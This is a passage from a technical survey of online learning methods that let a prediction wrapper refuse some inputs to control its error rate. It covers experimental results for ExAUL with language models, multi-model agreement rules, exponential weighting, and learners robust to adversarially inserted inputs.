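| Exp3-IX without unlocking | 24.6% | 34.4% | 35.6% |
| ExAUL | 18.1% | 19.9% | 25.4% |
| Exponential weighting with full feedback | 16.6% | 17.2% | 21.1% |

ExAUL met all three targets, and the version without unlocking met none. On Natural Questions, with 30,000 inputs, the theorem's best guarantee is 27.5%, which is far above the observed rates and barely below GPT-5.4's error rate without refusals. On TriviaQA with a 5% target, ExAUL came much closer to the target than the version without unlocking.

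Full feedback produced error rates well below the target, which is not necessarily an advantage. On ASQA, the full-feedback wrapper kept only 26.3% of claims, compared with 31.8% for ExAUL. It could probably have kept more and still met the 30% error target.

The loss function is a likely reason. It penalizes a refusal ε + 1/λ times as much as a wrong answer, so the best threshold in hindsight follows Chow's rule with κ equal to that ratio. With ε = 5% and 30,000 inputs, κ is 5.6%. A wrapper with this threshold therefore refuses any group of inputs with an error rate above 5.6%, even when the average error rate over all answers is well below the target.

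In the first section's example, half of the questions had a 1% chance of a wrong draft, 30% had an 8% chance and 20% had a 40% chance. A 5% error target allowed the wrapper to answer 83% of the questions. With the threshold that minimises ExAUL's loss, the wrapper answers only the safest half, with an error rate of 1%. If λ were lowered to 33 or less, minimising the loss would also mean answering the questions with an 8% chance of error, but the term A/λ would then add at least three percentage points to the guaranteed error rate.

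### Shifting questions

Lee and colleagues tested three kinds of shift between TriviaQA and Natural Questions, each with 30,000 questions and a target error rate of 10%. The stream switched once after 15,000 questions, alternated in blocks of 3,000, or changed gradually from one dataset to the other. When the stream switched from TriviaQA to Natural Questions, the error rate of Exp3-IX without unlocking rose sharply, while ExAUL's stayed close to the target. ExAUL also stayed close to the target when the stream switched to or from medical exam questions, though it refused more of the medical questions.

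The error rate depended on how many of the questions were hard. In random mixes of 60,000 questions, ExAUL with GPT-5.4 had an error rate of 7.0% when 20% came from Natural Questions and 13.8% when 80% did. With Llama 3.1, the rates were 8.2% and 13.0%. The higher rates exceed a 10% target but do not contradict the theorem, whose tightest bound for a stream of this length is 15.3%.

Changing the confidence score had a similar effect. Halfway through some streams, Lee and colleagues switched from a score based on sampled answers to one based on the model's token probabilities. After 30,000 questions, the error rate was not always below the target, but it moved closer to the target when they extended the streams to 180,000.

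### Adversarial and interactive tests

The adaptive adversary was GPT-5.4-mini, which chose questions from both datasets to try to make ExAUL send wrong answers and refuse right ones. The adversary had access to ExAUL's earlier decisions and whether each draft was right. At first it picked only hard questions, and ExAUL began to refuse more often. It then mixed in easy questions on which GPT-5.4 was right but not confident. ExAUL brought the error rate below the 20% target in this 15,000-round test.

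This adversary was much weaker than the one in the theorem, because it did not know the algorithm or the confidence scores and could choose only among real questions. The test therefore shows that ExAUL can withstand one plausible strategy, but not how it would perform against an adversary that knows the algorithm.

The interactive test simulated conversations in which GPT-5.4-mini asked questions about a passage and moved to a new one after at most ten questions. GPT-5.4 answered, and another copy of GPT-5.4-mini graded the answers. With a 10% target, ExAUL's error rate fell steadily and reached about 11% after 15,000 rounds, compared with about 19% without refusals. For that many rounds, the theorem's upper bound on the error rate is at best 20.7%, which is higher than the rate without refusals, so the practical case for ExAUL on streams of this length depends on the experiments.

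### Tied scores and false feedback

ExAUL's error rate exceeded low targets on Natural Questions with GPT-5.4. The confidence score was at its maximum for 44.5% of the questions, and 14.8% of those drafts were wrong. No threshold can separate these wrong drafts from the right ones, because they all have the same score. ExAUL answers all of them at any threshold below 1, so it moves towards refusing everything when the target is below 14.8%.

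That is the right direction, but the wrapper gives some answers before it reaches that point and a few afterwards. The total excess of errors stays within the bound, but the error rate among these few answers is above the target. The same problem appeared in streams that began with Natural Questions and later switched to TriviaQA. ExAUL uses the question only through the confidence score. Lee and colleagues suggest contextual bandits as future work, which can also use the question itself when choosing whether to answer.

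False feedback can also raise the true error rate, because the theorem limits only the errors that users report. On Natural Questions with a 20% target, Lee and colleagues turned 20% of the thumbs-downs into thumbs-ups. The true error rate rose from 18.1% to 19.5% with GPT-5.4, and from 19.9% to 22.3% with Llama 3.1.

The opposite error, a thumbs-down on a right answer, makes the wrapper more cautious but doesn't always lower the error rate. The rate fell to 18.3% with Llama 3.1 but rose to 22.4% with GPT-5.4. The tied scores probably explain the rise. If 20% of right answers get a thumbs-down, the reported error rate in the group with the maximum score rises from 14.8% to about 32%. No threshold then seems to meet the 20% target, so ExAUL refuses most inputs, including the ones it could have answered most safely.

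In all these tests, the wrapper received feedback after every answer, but many real users never press either button. If dissatisfied users respond more often than satisfied ones, the reported error rate will be too high. A wrapper that learns only from these responses may then refuse answers that meet the target.

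## Several base models under one refusal rule

A service may have several base models, such as language models from different developers. Disagreement between them indicates that at least one is wrong. *Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008) uses this disagreement in a framework where a learner may refuse to answer but must not give wrong answers.

### Answering only when the models agree

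Suppose one of N models is always right, but nobody knows which. The wrapper handles each input as follows:

1. Collect the predictions of all surviving models.
2. If they agree, give that prediction.
3. If they disagree, refuse, observe the true label and drop every model that was wrong.

This wrapper never makes an error. The perfect model is never removed, so when the remaining models agree, they agree with it. The wrapper also refuses at most N − 1 times, because every disagreement removes at least one of the other models. Both claims hold on any sequence, even if an adversary picks each input after seeing the earlier decisions. The wrapper needs labels only after refusals, since its answers are always right.

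The table follows eight models through six yes-or-no questions. Model 3 is the perfect one.

| Question | Survivors saying yes | Survivors saying no | Wrapper | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 6, 7, 8 | Refuses | Yes |
| 2 | none | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | Answers no | No |
| 3 | 4, 5 | 1, 2, 3 | Refuses | No |
| 4 | 1 | 2, 3 | Refuses | No |
| 5 | 2, 3 | none | Answers yes | Yes |
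| 6 | 2 | 3 | Refuses | No |

After four refusals, only model 3 is left, and the wrapper answers everything from then on. In the worst case, each disagreement eliminates only one model, so the wrapper refuses seven times.

The models may also refuse. Li and colleagues show that the wrapper can then refuse whenever any surviving model refuses or two of them disagree. If eight models each refuse at most 10 times, the wrapper refuses at most 80 + 7 = 87 times. (The formula printed in the paper subtracts the 7, but the proof adds it.)

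### Allowing a few errors

Sayedi, Zadimoghaddam and Blum (2010), in *Trading off Mistakes and Don't-Know Predictions*, let the wrapper make up to k errors, which can greatly reduce the number of refusals. They assume two possible labels and full feedback, and still assume that one model is perfect.

Suppose there are 100 models and the wrapper may make one error. It refuses if at least 10 models disagree with the majority, and otherwise answers with the majority. Each refusal removes at least 10 models, so there are at most 9 refusals before the first error. An error leaves at most 9 models, and the unanimity rule then needs at most 8 more refusals. The total is at most 17, compared with 99 when no errors are allowed. For N models and k errors, Sayedi and colleagues prove a limit of

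(k + 1) × N^(1/(k+1)) refusals.

They compare the problem to the egg-dropping puzzle, in which a player must find the highest floor of a building from which an egg survives a fall, using as few drops as possible. With one egg, the only safe method is to go up one floor at a time. With two, the player can skip several floors at a time with the first egg and, after it breaks, search the skipped floors one by one with the second. A broken egg corresponds to an error and a surviving egg to a refusal, so a wrapper that may make k errors is like a player with k + 1 eggs.

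The comparison leads to a better rule. Let k be the limit on errors and t the limit on errors and refusals combined. Suppose the wrapper can handle a models with limits k − 1 and t − 1, and b models with limits k and t − 1. It can then handle a + b + 1 models with limits k and t. If at most a models disagree with the majority, the wrapper gives the majority's answer, and at most a models remain if that answer is wrong. Otherwise, it refuses, and at most b models remain whichever side is right. The number of floors a player can search follows the same formula, with a floors remaining if the egg breaks and b if it survives.

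*The Extended Littlestone's Dimension for Learning with Mistakes and Abstentions* (Zhang and Chaudhuri, 2016) proves the limit that results from this recursion. The table compares the two limits for 1,000 models.

| Errors allowed | Limit on refusals (Sayedi and colleagues) | Limit on errors plus refusals (Zhang and Chaudhuri) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 999 |
| 1 | 63 | 44 |
| 2 | 30 | 18 |
| 3 | 22 | 12 |
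| 4 | 19 | 10 |

Allowing one error instead of none reduces the number of refusals far more than allowing any additional error does. With nine errors allowed, the wrapper never has to refuse, because it can follow the majority of the remaining models, and each error then rules out at least half of them.

### The extended Littlestone dimension

The limits in the table hold for any 1,000 models, but some sets of models require fewer refusals than others. Suppose each of 1,000 models answers yes to one question of its own and no to all others. With no errors allowed, the wrapper may have to refuse 999 times. If one error is allowed, it never has to refuse, because it can answer no until it is wrong, and that error reveals the perfect model.

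The Littlestone dimension of a set of models is the largest number of errors that an adversary can force on the best deterministic learner that always answers, if one model is perfect. In this example it is 1. Zhang and Chaudhuri extend the definition to learners that may refuse. Their dimension D(V, k) is the largest total number of errors and refusals that an adversary can force on the best deterministic wrapper that makes at most k errors.

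For a finite set V with more than one model, let V_yes and V_no be the models that say yes and no to an input on which they disagree. If k is at least 1, then

D(V, k) = 1 + max over such inputs of min{D(V_no, k − 1), D(V_yes, k − 1), max[D(V_yes, k), D(V_no, k)]}.

The three terms in the outer brackets cover a wrong "yes", a wrong "no" and a refusal. When k = 0, only the refusal term remains. D is 0 when one model is left. The optimal wrapper calculates all three terms for each input and takes the option with the lowest value. This requires considering every way the stream could continue, which soon becomes impractical for large sets of models.

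### When the best model makes errors

All the rules so far drop a model after one error, so they can fail if the supposedly perfect model makes even one. In the table of eight models, suppose the right answer to question 3 was yes. The unanimity rule then drops models 1, 2 and 3 and keeps 4 and 5. The wrapper can refuse at most once more, because after that either one model is left or the two always agree. If the remaining models are wrong on 30% of later inputs, so is the wrapper, even if model 3 never makes another error.

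The wrapper cannot detect its errors, because in this framework it gets labels only after refusals and it has stopped refusing. With full feedback it would detect its next error, but it would then have to drop its remaining models and have none left to use. The limit of N − 1 refusals holds even when no model is perfect, so a low number of refusals is not evidence that the answers are right.

Zhang and Chaudhuri relax the assumption so that the best model may make up to l errors. If the wrapper is allowed k errors and k is at least l, they limit its errors and refusals together to

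e × (k + 1) × N^(1/(k+1−l)), where e ≈ 2.718.

With eight models and l = 20, this limit is about 457 for k = 20 but only 100 for k = 25. Allowing a few more errors lowers the limit because the wrapper can follow the majority more often.

If k is smaller than l, the number of refusals can grow without limit, even with a single model. Suppose the model may make two errors (l = 2) and the wrapper only one (k = 1). The adversary makes the wrapper's first answer wrong, whichever label it gives. The model has then made at most one error, so it could be right or wrong on the next input, and either label could be wrong. The wrapper has to refuse every later input to stay within its limit, while the adversary can let the model be right on all of them. Zhang and Chaudhuri prove a similar result for wrappers that answer at random.

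A fixed number of errors can be converted to an error rate if the length of the stream and l are known. For example, suppose the best of eight models makes at most 20,000 errors on a million inputs. If the wrapper may make 25,000 errors, the limit on errors and refusals is about 68,000. The wrapper therefore gives at least 932,000 answers, of which at most 2.7% are wrong. The proof does not apply if the best model makes more than 20,000 errors.

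### Exponential weights over several models

Exponential weighting needs no assumption about the best model. The wrapper applies SafePredict's update to N + 1 experts, which are the N models and the expert that always refuses. A model that makes an error loses some weight but remains in use. Kocak and colleagues run SafePredict with only one model, but they state the two facts behind their proof for any number of experts, so the proof extends to several models with one change.

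The always-refusing expert starts with weight u. The wrapper's regret against this expert is again L* − εT*, where L* is the expected number of wrong answers and T* is the expected number of answers.

The total mix loss still exceeds the always-refusing expert's loss by at most (1/η) ln(1/u). This limit depends only on that expert's weight, so adding models does not change it.

The expected loss in a round exceeds the mix loss by at most η times the variance of the experts' losses, if η is at most 1.79. This variance is no larger than the average squared distance of the losses from ε. That distance is zero for the always-refusing expert and at most 1 − ε for a model (for ε below 1/2), so the average is at most (1 − ε)² times the probability of answering. Adding up all rounds gives

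L* − εT* ≤ (1/η) ln(1/u) + (1 − ε)² η T*.

With the best η,

L*/T* ≤ ε + 2(1 − ε) √(ln(1/u) / T*).

The bound depends on u but not on N, the number of base models. With u = 0.5 and ε = 5%, the permitted excess after 10,000 expected answers is again 1.6 percentage points.

The proof differs from SafePredict's only in replacing V*, the variance of the number of answers, with T*. With one model, the gap disappears when the wrapper is almost certain to answer, but with several, the gap can remain even when the wrapper is certain to answer, because it may still divide its weight between models that disagree. The wrapper can choose η without knowing T* in advance by using the doubling trick on the sum of the actual variances, which grows slowly once a single model has nearly all the weight.

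### The time needed to find a good model

The number of models instead affects how long the wrapper refuses before it settles on a good one. Suppose u = 0.5 and the N models share the other half equally. The always-refusing expert then starts with N times the weight of each model. If one model has an error rate r below ε, its weight catches up after about

ln(N) / (η(ε − r)) rounds.

If ε = 5%, r = 2%, η = 0.5 and the good model's errors come at regular intervals, the expected number of refusals over an endless stream is at most about 45 for one model, 146 for eight, 461 for 1,000 and 921 for a million. Each tenfold increase in the number of models adds only about 150 refusals. A lower η or a smaller margin between r and ε slows the search.

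Equal starting weights for all N + 1 experts would shorten this initial period of refusals. However, u would then be 1/(N + 1), so the bound on the error rate would depend on N. With 1,000 models and 10,000 expected answers, the permitted excess would rise from 1.6 to 5.0 percentage points. A service that mainly needs a low error rate should therefore keep u at one half and accept the extra refusals.

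Like SafePredict, this wrapper needs full feedback. After every refusal, it must learn which of the models would have been right.

### Models that are good at different things

The wrapper evaluates each model by its total loss over all inputs. Suppose half of a service's questions are medical and half are legal. One model is wrong on 1% of medical questions and 30% of legal ones, and the other has the reverse error rates. Both are wrong on 15.5% of questions overall. With a 5% target, the wrapper soon refuses almost everything, even though one model is reliable on medical questions and the other on legal ones.

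The service can fix this by adding an expert that uses the medical model for medical questions and the legal model for legal ones. This expert is wrong on only 1% of questions, and the wrapper learns to follow it. But someone has to define the expert, and the wrapper has to tell the two kinds of question apart before it answers.

If nobody knows which model is best at which subject, the wrapper can include every possible assignment of models to subjects. With eight models and ten subjects, there are 8¹⁰ assignments, or about a billion. The settling time grows only with the logarithm of this number, so if one assignment has an error rate of 1%, the wrapper needs roughly 1,040 rounds at η = 0.5. An assignment's total loss is the sum of its losses on each subject, so the wrapper can store 80 weights instead of a billion, one for each pair of model and subject, plus the weight of the always-refusing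 expert.

The experts can also refuse some inputs themselves, like those of Cortes and colleagues. In the example, one expert could use the medical model and refuse legal questions, and the other could do the reverse. If each refusal has a loss of 5%, their average loss is 3%, which is lower than the loss from always refusing, and the bound on the error rate still holds. But the wrapper follows only one expert at a time, so it answers only about half of all questions, whereas the expert that combines the two models would let it answer nearly all of them.

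Combining predictions can also help when no single model is good enough. If three models each have an error rate of 10% and their errors are independent, their majority vote is wrong only 2.8% of the time. A wrapper with a 5% error target would refuse almost everything if the three models were its only experts, but it could meet the target if the majority vote were also an expert. *Learning to Abstain from Binary Prediction* (2016) gives a more elaborate way to combine a set of models into a single refusing classifier. It uses a large set of unlabelled test inputs, as well as labelled data to estimate how accurate the models are. Its analysis requires i.i.d. data, but the wrapper would be valid without that assumption if it used the classifier as an expert under exponential weights.

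### A fixed penalty for each refusal

Other online methods give each refusal a fixed loss c and try to minimise the total loss. Neu and Zhivotovskiy (2020), in *Fast Rates for Online Prediction with Abstention*, study this problem for two labels, full feedback and c below 1/2. Their algorithm also uses exponential weights, but only over the N models, and refuses when the models disagree:

1. Find the label with the most weight behind it, and let p be its share of the weight.
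2. Refuse with probability 2(1 − p), and otherwise give that label.
3. Observe the true label and update the weights.

If models with 90% of the weight predict "yes", the learner refuses with probability 20%. It always refuses when the weight is evenly split and never when all models agree.

With η = 2(1 − 2c), the learner's expected total loss exceeds the number of errors of the best model by at most

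ln(N) / (2(1 − 2c)).

For eight models and c = 0.4, this regret is at most 5.2 for a stream of any length. Without refusals, the standard bound for a million inputs is about 1,020. The bound improves because the learner can refuse when the weighted vote is close. If models with a share r of the weight are wrong, a learner that follows one model, drawn at random in proportion to weight, has an expected loss of r. The rule above lowers this loss by (1 − 2c) times the smaller of r and 1 − r, which is enough to close the gap between the expected loss and the mix loss.

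This low regret does not limit the error rate among answers. If all eight models always agree and are wrong on 30% of inputs, the learner never refuses, and 30% of its answers are wrong. Its regret is zero because it does exactly as well as the best model. Setting c to 5% would not help, because the learner would still never refuse.

The bound does imply that the learner is nearly as reliable as the best model. If the best model's error rate is at most c, the learner's loss from each refusal is at least that model's average loss per input. In the example with c = 0.4, the learner's expected number of wrong answers is therefore at most the best model's error rate times the expected number of answers, plus 5.2. A user who knows that one of the models meets the target could reasonably prefer this method because it doesn't need an initial period in which an always-refusing expert has half the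 weight.

In the setting of Cortes and colleagues, one of the experts can be one that always refuses. Low regret then limits the error rate among answers to roughly c, provided that the learner answers often enough. If c is 30% and the best expert answers everything with a 20% error rate, a learner with zero regret can still have an error rate far above a 5% target. A user who sets c to the real cost of a refusal, such as the price of a doctor's extra test, will therefore usually get a limit that differs from the target ε.

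## Streams into which an adversary inserts inputs

The rule of answering only when all surviving models agree may need N − 1 refusals for N models, so it does not limit the number of refusals when the list of candidates is infinite. It is also designed for streams in which an adversary may choose every input, and few real streams are like that. *Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention* (Goel, Hanneke and colleagues, 2023) studies a stream of i.i.d. inputs into which an adversary can insert any number of others. It does not penalize refusals on the inserted inputs.

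### The inserted-input model

Before the first round, the adversary fixes the distribution of ordinary inputs and the true labelling rule, which belongs to a known class of yes-or-no rules. Each round then has three steps:

1. The adversary decides whether to insert an input of its choice. If it does not, the input is a fresh draw from the distribution.
2. The learner sees the input, but not where it came from, and answers yes, answers no or refuses.
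3. The learner sees the right label, which follows the true rule even if the adversary chose the input.

The learner is penalized for errors in every round, but for refusals only on inputs the adversary did not insert. It never finds out which of its refusals were penalized. This setting is an online version of PQ learning without the clean training set or the batch of test inputs. The guarantees limit the number of errors, whereas SafePredict controls the error rate among answers.

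These methods use a class of candidate rules to choose their answers. The class must be known and must contain a correct rule. The methods therefore cannot be applied to an arbitrary black box such as a language model, and are not wrappers in the strict sense.

Blanchard and colleagues give an example that fits the model well. A processor can guess which way a program will branch and start work early, or wait until the condition resolves. A wrong guess wastes work, while waiting loses the speed-up. That loss matters for ordinary programs but not for inputs designed to slow the machine down. The true branch always becomes known and is never mislabelled.

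### When to risk an error

Suppose the inputs are numbers between 0 and 1, and the correct label is yes at or above an unknown cut-off and no below it. The class of such threshold rules has VC dimension 1, but if the learner always has to answer, an adversary can cause an error in every round by inserting numbers closer and closer to the cut-off.

A learner that refuses every input between the highest one known to be labeled "no" and the lowest one known to be labeled "yes" never makes an error, and it rarely refuses ordinary inputs. The latest of n ordinary inputs can fall into this gap only if it is the highest "no" or the lowest "yes" among them, which has a probability of at most 2/n. Over 10,000 ordinary inputs, this adds up to at most about 20 wrongful refusals on average. Inputs inserted by an adversary don't raise this bound, because they can only narrow the gap.

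For most classes, however, requiring certainty is too strict. If the yes labels form an interval and every label so far has been no, as in the PQ learning example, a learner that answers only when it is certain refuses every new input. It would do better to answer no until it makes an error. That error reveals a point inside the interval, and finding the two ends then takes at most about 40 wrongful refusals in 10,000 inputs. The learner should risk an error when the error would rule out much of the class. Goel and colleagues make the same point with unions of intervals.

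### A known input distribution

Blanchard and colleagues turn this idea into a general rule for a learner that knows the distribution of ordinary inputs. Let V be the set of rules still in play. For each k, let ρₖ be the probability that V shatters k fresh ordinary inputs, so ρ₁ is the probability that the rules in V disagree on a single one. For a class of VC dimension d, the weighted shattering potential is

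Θ(V) = 1 + βρ₁ + β²ρ₂ + … + β^d ρ_d,

where β is a positive number that the user chooses. If V is empty, Θ is 0. The learner handles each input as follows:

1. Compute the potential of the rules in V that say yes to the input, and of those that say no.
2. If both are above three quarters of Θ(V), refuse.
3. Otherwise, give the label with the larger potential.
4. If the answer was wrong, remove the rules that agreed with it from V.

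An error leaves the learner with the smaller of the two potentials, which is at most three quarters of Θ(V) because the learner would otherwise have refused. The potential starts at (1 + β)^d or less, and it never falls below 1 while the true rule is in V. The number of errors is therefore at most

d × log(1 + β) / log(4/3).

The limit on wrongful refusals comes from a property of shattering. If the yes rules and the no rules for an input both shatter the same k other inputs, then V shatters all k + 1 inputs together. An ordinary input can leave both potentials large only if it extends an unusually large share of the shattered sets. This is rare when β is large, because larger sets have β times the weight in Θ. Blanchard and colleagues prove that the learner refuses an ordinary input with probability at most 2/β, so it makes at most 2T/β expected wrongful refusals in T rounds.

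For d = 1 and T = β = 10,000, these limits are 32 errors and two wrongful refusals. In the cut-off example with uniformly distributed inputs, the potential Θ starts at 10,001. If the first input is 0.3, a yes would reduce Θ to 3,001 and a no would reduce it to 7,001, so the learner answers no. An adversary who keeps inserting the midpoint of the remaining range can cause 14 errors. After that, the range is shorter than 1/10,000 and the learner always refuses the midpoint.

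The original learner of Goel and colleagues follows one ρₖ at a time, starting with k = d, and its error count restarts at each level. For d = 10 and 10,000 inputs, its limits are roughly 1,000 errors and 60 wrongful refusals, versus 320 and two for the learner that uses the weighted potential. Both learners withstand adaptive adversaries. They also work with answered-only feedback, because the proofs need only the labels that reveal errors.

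Knowing the distribution is a strong assumption because the potential gives enormous weight to very small probabilities. Edelman and Goel (2026) note in *Reliable Abstention under Adversarial Injections* that the original learner would naively need a number of samples that grows like T to a power proportional to d.

### AbstainBoost

A learner that doesn't know the distribution could try to estimate the shattering probabilities from past inputs, but the adversary controls part of the history. To estimate ρ₁, the learner might hide each past label in turn and count how often the other labels fail to determine it. If the adversary inserts a thousand copies of one input, the copies determine each other's labels and the estimate falls towards zero, although nothing has changed for ordinary inputs.

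Yu and Blanchard get around this in *Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions* by trying every possible guess about which inputs are ordinary. Their algorithm, AbstainBoost, works roughly as follows:

1. For every set of rounds up to a certain size, and every way of labelling them, create an expert that assumes these rounds were ordinary.
2. Have each expert estimate the shattering probabilities from its own set and run a version of Goel and colleagues' learner with these estimates. Drop experts that make too many errors.
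3. Ignore the first s answers of each expert.
4. If enough of the experts still answer, give the majority's label. Otherwise, refuse.

One of the experts has picked only ordinary rounds and labelled them all correctly, so it makes few errors and few wrongful refusals. Step 3 ensures that the majority is seldom wrong, because an expert that has given many more than s answers, only a few of them wrong, must be right most of the time. The full algorithm repeats steps 3 and 4 in several layers with different values of s.

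Against an oblivious adversary, the number of errors grows no faster than T^(3α), and the number of wrongful refusals no faster than d²T^(1−α) times a power of log T, for any α up to 1/3. With α = 1/4, both bounds grow roughly like T^(3/4). This was the first such guarantee for every class of finite VC dimension, but it is purely theoretical. Even for d = 1, the bound on the best expert's wrongful refusals falls below the number of inputs only if the expert's set contains about five million ordinary inputs, and there are astronomically many possible sets of that size.

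### Counting free labels

Blanchard and colleagues later found a single learner that does better against oblivious adversaries. A set of past inputs is free if the class can produce every combination of labels on it while agreeing with all the other past labels. The new potential is the sum of β^(size of the set) over all free sets, including the empty one, where β is now a small number such as √(d/T). The learner computes this potential with the new input labelled yes and then labelled no, and applies the same three-quarters test.

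Inserted copies no longer distort the result, because they are not free and so add nothing to the sum, and because the learner never divides by the number of inputs.

For example, suppose that exactly one part in a warehouse is faulty, and each rule in the class labels a different part yes. After n parts that were all fine, each of their labels is free, meaning that the other labels don't determine it. With β = 0.01, the potential is 1 + 0.01n. Labelling the next part yes would determine all the other labels and leave a potential of 1.01. The learner refuses as long as 1.01 is more than three quarters of 1 + 0.01n, which is true for the first 35 parts. After that it answers no, and it makes at most one error.

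In general, a new label can raise the potential by a factor of at most 1 + β, while an error lowers it by at least a quarter. The potential starts at 1 and never falls below 1. If there are M errors in T rounds, it follows that

(3/4)^M × (1 + β)^(T − M) ≥ 1,

so M is at most about 3.5βT.

The argument about refusals uses exchangeability. Blanchard and colleagues show that, in a history with i ordinary inputs, the learner would refuse at most about 2d/β of them if each were placed last in turn. Reordering the ordinary inputs changes neither the potential nor an oblivious adversary's inputs, so the latest ordinary input is equally likely to be any of the i. The learner therefore refuses it with probability at most about 2d/(βi).

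The table gives the resulting limits for d = 1.

| | 10,000 inputs | 1,000,000 inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Known distribution, β = T | 32 errors, 2 wrongful refusals | 48 errors, 2 wrongful refusals |
| Unknown distribution, β = 1/√T | 334 errors, about 1,000 wrongful refusals | 3,462 errors, about 14,500 wrongful refusals |

A refined version gives older inputs more weight, which removes a logarithmic factor from the limit on refusals. For any α in [0, 1), the user can then choose β so that errors grow no faster than T^α and wrongful refusals no faster than dT^(1−α). The smallest sum of these two bounds is about √(dT).

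These proofs require only that the ordinary inputs be exchangeable, so they hold even if the adversary also chooses those inputs, provided they arrive in random order.

The practical obstacle is that finding all the free sets would typically take time exponential in d. Blanchard and colleagues leave open whether an efficient algorithm exists.

### Why the unknown distribution costs so much

No algorithm could bring the limits for an unknown distribution close to those for a known one. Edelman and Goel prove that, for some class of VC dimension 1, every learner that does not know the distribution is expected to make a total of at least order √T errors and wrongful refusals.

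In this construction, the inputs are nodes of a tree, and each rule outputs yes along one path from the root to a leaf. Suppose the stream has 100 blocks of 100 inputs. The first block contains random children of the root, the next contains random children of the path's second node, and so on. Each node has 100 children, only one of which is on the path. Until that child appears, a learner that answers on a new child has at least a 1% chance of being wrong.

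The adversary picks one block at random to be ordinary and inserts all the others. The blocks look alike to the learner. Each refusal therefore has a 1% chance of being wrongful, and answering is as risky as refusing.

About 43 inputs in each block are risky in this way, or 4,300 in the whole stream. The expected total of errors and wrongful refusals is therefore at least about 43, whatever the learner does. With 1,000 blocks of 1,000 inputs and 1,000 children per node, this lower bound rises to about 430. A learner that knows the distribution can recognise the ordinary block, and its total on a stream of that length is at most 50, by the bound in the table.

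Changing the size and number of blocks gives the whole tradeoff between errors and wrongful refusals. Blanchard and colleagues combine up to d copies of the tree and show that an adversary can force a learner with at most A expected wrongful refusals to make on the order of dT/A errors, or T if that is smaller. This matches their algorithm's guarantee up to constant factors, but the constants are still far apart. For 10,000 inputs, the limits are 334 and 1,000.

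### Robust witnesses

The learner that counts free sets follows a template from Edelman and Goel. In this template, the learner scores every small group of past inputs, adds up the scores, and answers only if an error would lower the total by enough. Edelman and Goel look for robust witnesses, which are groups that help settle the label of another input and still do so whatever correctly labelled inputs the adversary adds.

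The main example is a class of rules that divide the plane into a yes side and a no side with a straight line. If a past point b lies further towards the yes side than another past point a, then moving from any known yes point in the direction from a to b leads only to other yes points, so the order of two points can settle the label of a third. For each pair, the score counts how many of the three possible orders (a further, b further, or level) still fit the labels of the other points.

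Edelman and Goel limit wrongful refusals by showing that few ordinary inputs are attackable, meaning that some set of insertions would make the learner refuse them. Robustness implies that only a few inputs in any large group are attackable, and because the inputs are exchangeable, the latest one is unlikely to be among them. This argument allows for insertions tailored to each input, so it works against adaptive adversaries. For lines in the plane, the total number of errors and wrongful refusals grows roughly like T^(2/3).

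Earlier work showed that correctly labelled insertions can defeat any learner of this class that must always answer, unless the inputs keep some distance from the dividing line. In that setting, the attacker may use many insertions to cause an error on one chosen input. Here, such an attack adds only one error to the total if the learner refuses the inserted inputs or answers them correctly.

Edelman and Goel's method also covers axis-aligned rectangles, but it leaves open the case of halfspaces in three or more dimensions.

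### Adaptive adversaries

If the adversary adapts, the counting argument for free sets fails. The insertions may depend on earlier ordinary inputs, so reordering those inputs could also change the insertions. The inputs that could have come last then no longer share the same history.

Against an adaptive adversary, Blanchard and colleagues again use one expert for each guess about which inputs are ordinary. The adversary can see the inputs behind an expert's estimates and steer the expert towards a set of rules for which those estimates are wrong. The estimates must therefore be accurate for every set of rules the expert could reach.

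A learner can limit both errors and wrongful refusals if the class has a finite reduction dimension D. Fixing the labels of on the order of d log T inputs leaves a smaller set of rules from the class. D is finite if, for any n ≥ D test inputs, at most n^D different sets can result. Errors then grow no faster than T^α + d²D log⁴T, and wrongful refusals no faster than d²D T^(1−α) log⁴T.

Linear classifiers, which divide a p-dimensional space with a line, plane or higher-dimensional equivalent, have a finite reduction dimension. The bounds are of order T^α + p⁵ log⁵T for errors and p⁵T^(1−α) log⁵T for wrongful refusals. Their dependence on T is close to the best possible, but the other factors are very large. For lines in the plane and a million inputs, p⁵ log⁵T is about 16 million, which exceeds the number of inputs, so the error bound is uninformative unless its constant is very small. Edelman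 and Goel's T^(2/3) guarantee is more useful for lines in the plane on streams of any realistic length.

Nobody knows whether a learner can withstand adaptive adversaries for every class of finite VC dimension when the distribution is unknown.

### Answered-only feedback

When the learner sees labels only for the inputs it answers, it cannot simply store every label it receives. Its own decisions would then determine which examples enter its history, which would break exchangeability, as happened in the first version of CAP.

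For this case, Blanchard and colleagues' learner stores every input without its label and uses labels only to remove rules after errors. The potential now counts the sets of stored inputs that the remaining rules shatter. Which rules remain depends on the order of the ordinary inputs, so the proof must cover every set of rules the learner could reach. To limit the number of these sets, the learner returns to the full class at regular intervals but keeps the stored inputs.

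Against an oblivious adversary, this learner makes at most about 14βT errors, four times the limit for the simpler learner with full feedback. It wrongly refuses on the order of d/β + d log³T inputs. The proof uses the independence of the ordinary inputs, which the full-feedback proof does not, and whether exchangeability would be enough is an open question. The guarantee for adaptive adversaries also holds with answered-only feedback, with the same dependence on T, d and D.

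### One wrong label

All these proofs assume that the true rule is in the class and that every label follows it. Goel and colleagues acknowledge that their techniques rely strongly on this assumption, and a single wrong label can break the learner.

In the cut-off example, suppose the learner for a known distribution runs with β = 10,000 and the true cut-off is 0.5. The first input is 0.9. The learner correctly answers yes, but the recorded label is no. The learner treats its answer as an error and removes every cut-off up to 0.9, including the true one. At the next input between 0.5 and 0.9, it answers no, receives the label yes, and removes all the remaining cut-offs.

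V is now empty, so both potentials are zero. Neither is above three quarters of zero, so the learner never refuses again. It breaks ties in a fixed way and therefore gives every input the same label. On 10,000 uniformly distributed inputs, about half of its answers are wrong, while the theorem's bound is 32 errors. Refusing everything once V is empty would prevent these errors, but the learner would then wrongly refuse nearly all ordinary inputs.

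The same thing can happen with accurate labels if no rule in the class is correct. Suppose the right label is yes only between 0.3 and 0.6. No cut-off fits both a yes at 0.5 and a no at 0.8, so a learner that errs on both has no rules left.

No algorithm can keep the total of errors and wrongful refusals low when label noise is steady. Suppose a random 1% of labels are wrong. If the learner answers an ordinary input, it disagrees with the recorded label with probability at least 1%, and if it refuses, the refusal is wrongful. Over a million ordinary inputs, the expected total is at least 10,000, compared with a limit of 50 when the labels are accurate and the distribution is known.

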